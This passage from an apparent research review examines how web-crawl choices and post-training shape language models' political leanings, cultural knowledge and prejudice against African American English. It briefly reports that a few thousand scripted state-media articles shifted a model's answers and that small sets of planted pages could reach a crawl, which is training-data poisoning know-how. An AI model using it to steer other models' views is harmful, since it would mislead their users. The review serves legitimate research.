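| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
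| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Ranked answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

These correlations are high, but each is based on only eight issues. The four pretraining corpora also take similar positions, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them, so Falcon's answers would probably match Dolma 3 about as well as they match RefinedWeb, the corpus Falcon was trained on. The study therefore can't show that each model follows its own corpus. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not a cause.

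They infer from the similarity that filtering changes a corpus's overall political direction very little. But all four corpora contain at least some text from Common Crawl, so the similarity may partly reflect a shared source. A corpus from an independent crawler would be a better test.

Tracing cultural knowledge is more direct, because researchers can count how often a word occurs near the name of a culture. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) examines what a model produces when asked about aspects of different cultures, such as food or clothing. It separates items that the model has memorised for a particular culture from items it produces for many. Under the study's hypothesis, a model might name T-shirts for every culture because the word is so frequent in the pretraining text that the model produces it instead of more specific answers. That would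 show a gap in the model's knowledge, not a preference for one culture's values.

### Dialect prejudice

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) examined how models judge people who write in African American English. Tests of this kind give a model text in one dialect or another, without mentioning race, and ask it to judge the writer. According to a summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models described African Americans fairly positively when the prompt named their race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect implied it. The gap was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose developers had used human feedback in post-training.

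Later tests still find this covert prejudice. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that the prejudice grew when a model judged tweets in two dialects together instead of one at a time. Naming the dialect also made it stronger, contrary to earlier work. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested judgements about housing, including Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin among the varieties. They found bias linked to both racial identity and the prestige of a variety.

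None of these studies shows that the scarcity of a dialect in a corpus causes the prejudice. Scarcity could explain why a model handles a dialect poorly, but the model could learn prejudice against its speakers from standard-English text about them. Adding text in the dialect might then improve competence without reducing the prejudice, particularly if much of that text consisted of lyrics or companies' imitations of the dialect.

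Post-training can also add bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. These models often gave lower scores to text in African American Language than to other text, and were on average 4% less accurate on African American Language.

### The case that post-training matters more

If post-training determines which opinions a chatbot expresses, a skewed crawl may hardly affect them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this objection. The researchers put policy questions from two large US voter surveys to three base models and the post-trained version of each. They then placed the answers on a scale where strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4 in 2022.

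The base models were mostly near the political centre. Every post-trained version was further left, close to the average strong Democrat:

| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 survey | Shift to the left, 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 1.0 | 1.6 |

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked such changes during post-training. The usual first step, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers. When the examples came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally on immigration. Most of the change came in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the model's neutrality hardly changed, but its support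 for immigration rose by 15 points.

The next step, preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It usually changed the models' positions less, because both answers in a pair tended to express similar values. But there were exceptions, including one method that raised support on climate questions by 27 points.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same argument to culture. It describes an evaluation in which five GPT models gave answers close to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. It attributes such preferences mainly to fine-tuning. On this view, a chatbot's values reflect its developers' choices more than the languages in the crawl.

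These results seem to conflict with Ceron and colleagues' finding that most base models have the same political direction as post-trained ones, but the two studies measure different things. Suppose a base model scores 0.10, −0.10 and 0.05 on three issues, and its post-trained version scores 0.60, −0.60 and 0.30. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, even though post-training made every position six times stronger. Pretraining could therefore set the pattern of a model's positions, while post-training could determine how strong they are.

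Base models also answer questionnaires badly, which may make their political leanings look weaker than they are. Aldahoul and colleagues excluded a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version chose the first answer listed on every question. The three models they kept averaged near the political center because they gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers, not moderate answers to each question.

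### What post-training leaves behind

The experiment on Chinese state media partly addresses the objection, because the effect remained after post-training in English. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a similar result by Tice and colleagues, who pretrained models on documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. The models' behaviour shifted to match, and the shift persisted through post-training.

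How much of an earlier preference survives depends on the method. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They varied the share of Democratic answers from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. The models' answers became more lopsided than the examples on questions the training set covered, and shifted less on other questions.

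They then tried to remove these preferences from a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set brought every version back to the middle, however partisan it had been. A common form of preference optimisation left the models close to where they started, and the most partisan ones moved to the middle only when a clear majority of the examples came from the other side. The original preferences came from fine-tuning rather than web text, so the experiment shows only that later training does not automatically erase earlier training.

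Post-training has a smaller effect on questions its examples don't cover, which matters for local subjects. Developers are likely to include abortion and immigration in their examples, but probably not a dispute over a dam in northern Laos. On that dispute, a model has little to rely on except its pretraining text.

Prejudice against dialects suggests that post-training can correct what a model writes about a group without removing the underlying association. However, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* proposes fine-tuning a model to give equivalent tweets in two dialects the same score, and describes this as an effective remedy. Developers can only correct a bias this way if they know about it.

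*The Neutral Mask* (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in Llama 3.1's internal activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. It then compared the base and post-trained versions on 84 prompts and concluded, in the words of its title, that alignment training leaves "partisan structure intact". Because a model needs such a structure simply to recognise partisan writing, this is good evidence that the knowledge remains but weaker evidence that the model still favours a side.

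Web text can also influence post-training indirectly. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made models more neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. Liu and colleagues found that a model could pass on its preferences to a smaller one that learned from its answers, even when none of the questions asked for an opinion. If a model had picked up a leaning from its crawl, models trained on its answers might pick it up too, without training on the same pages.

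The strongest reply is that post-training can teach a chatbot to speak respectfully about a village, but can't teach it the history of the village's flood unless someone includes that history in the examples. A chatbot with a search tool could look it up if the page is still online and the search engine has indexed it, but search has its own skews. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to consult on territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims, even though the models themselves hadn't changed.

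### How small a share is enough

A tiny share of a very large corpus can still be a lot of text. English FineWeb has more than 15 trillion tokens, and about 0.03% of the documents in a sample were labeled African American Language. If that share holds for the whole corpus and the labeled documents are of average length, they contain about 4.5 billion tokens, more than the 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia in GPT-3's training data. Even if only 40% of the labels are right, that leaves about 1.8 billion tokens of African American Language.

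That might be enough for a model to learn the dialect's grammar, especially since the dialect shares most of its vocabulary with other English. Training on one language can also affect a model's answers in related languages. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, training on simplified Chinese changed answers in traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with it. If competence carries over in a similar way, a crawler could collect too little of a language for years without making models noticeably bad at it.

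Knowledge carries over from one text to another less easily than grammar does. A model can't learn who runs a neighbourhood clinic from a billion tokens of song lyrics, and a page about one village can't replace a page about another. The number of separate sources therefore matters more for knowledge than for grammar, and so does the loss of sites that crawlers don't visit.

The amount of text needed to change a model's opinions seems to depend on how much competing text there is. The 6,400 scripted articles that changed Llama 2's answers would make up only three in every million pages of Common Crawl's October 2026 snapshot. Seven unknown domains could supply that many under the 2022 limits. But Llama 2's original training data contained relatively little Chinese, and the articles repeated the same official phrases. The same number of English articles about abortion would compete with a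 vast amount of text on all sides.

### No direct test of crawl schedules

No published study appears to have trained models on pages collected under different crawl schedules and measured the models' values, command of dialects or political viewpoints. The closest experiments, by Yu and colleagues and by Badoni and colleagues, scored their models only on benchmarks. Ostendorff suggests that future work train small models, with about a billion parameters, on pages chosen by different crawl policies, but this would also be a test of quality.

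Once such models exist, testing their opinions would add little to the cost. The main difficulty is that small base models often give invalid or inconsistent answers to questionnaires, as Pythia did when Ceron and colleagues tested it. Researchers would need to give every model the same post-training or compare the probabilities each model assigns to different statements. They would also need to train several models on each crawl, because two training runs on the same text can differ by chance.

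The sites a crawl reaches affect both the subjects a model learns about and the views on those subjects in its training text. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) separates the two by holding the subjects fixed. It trains the same models on 52,304 political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopaedia, using only articles that appear in both.

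Invented facts would give a cleaner test of what a model has learned. *LECAT* (2026) trains a 68-million-parameter model from scratch on short stories with inserted statements about made-up groups, such as that "valins" are poor. Researchers could place similar statements on well-linked and poorly linked sites in a stored copy of the web, run two crawlers over it from different seeds, and train a small model on the pages each one collects. Since no other text mentions valins, a model could learn about them only if its crawler had fetched one of those pages.
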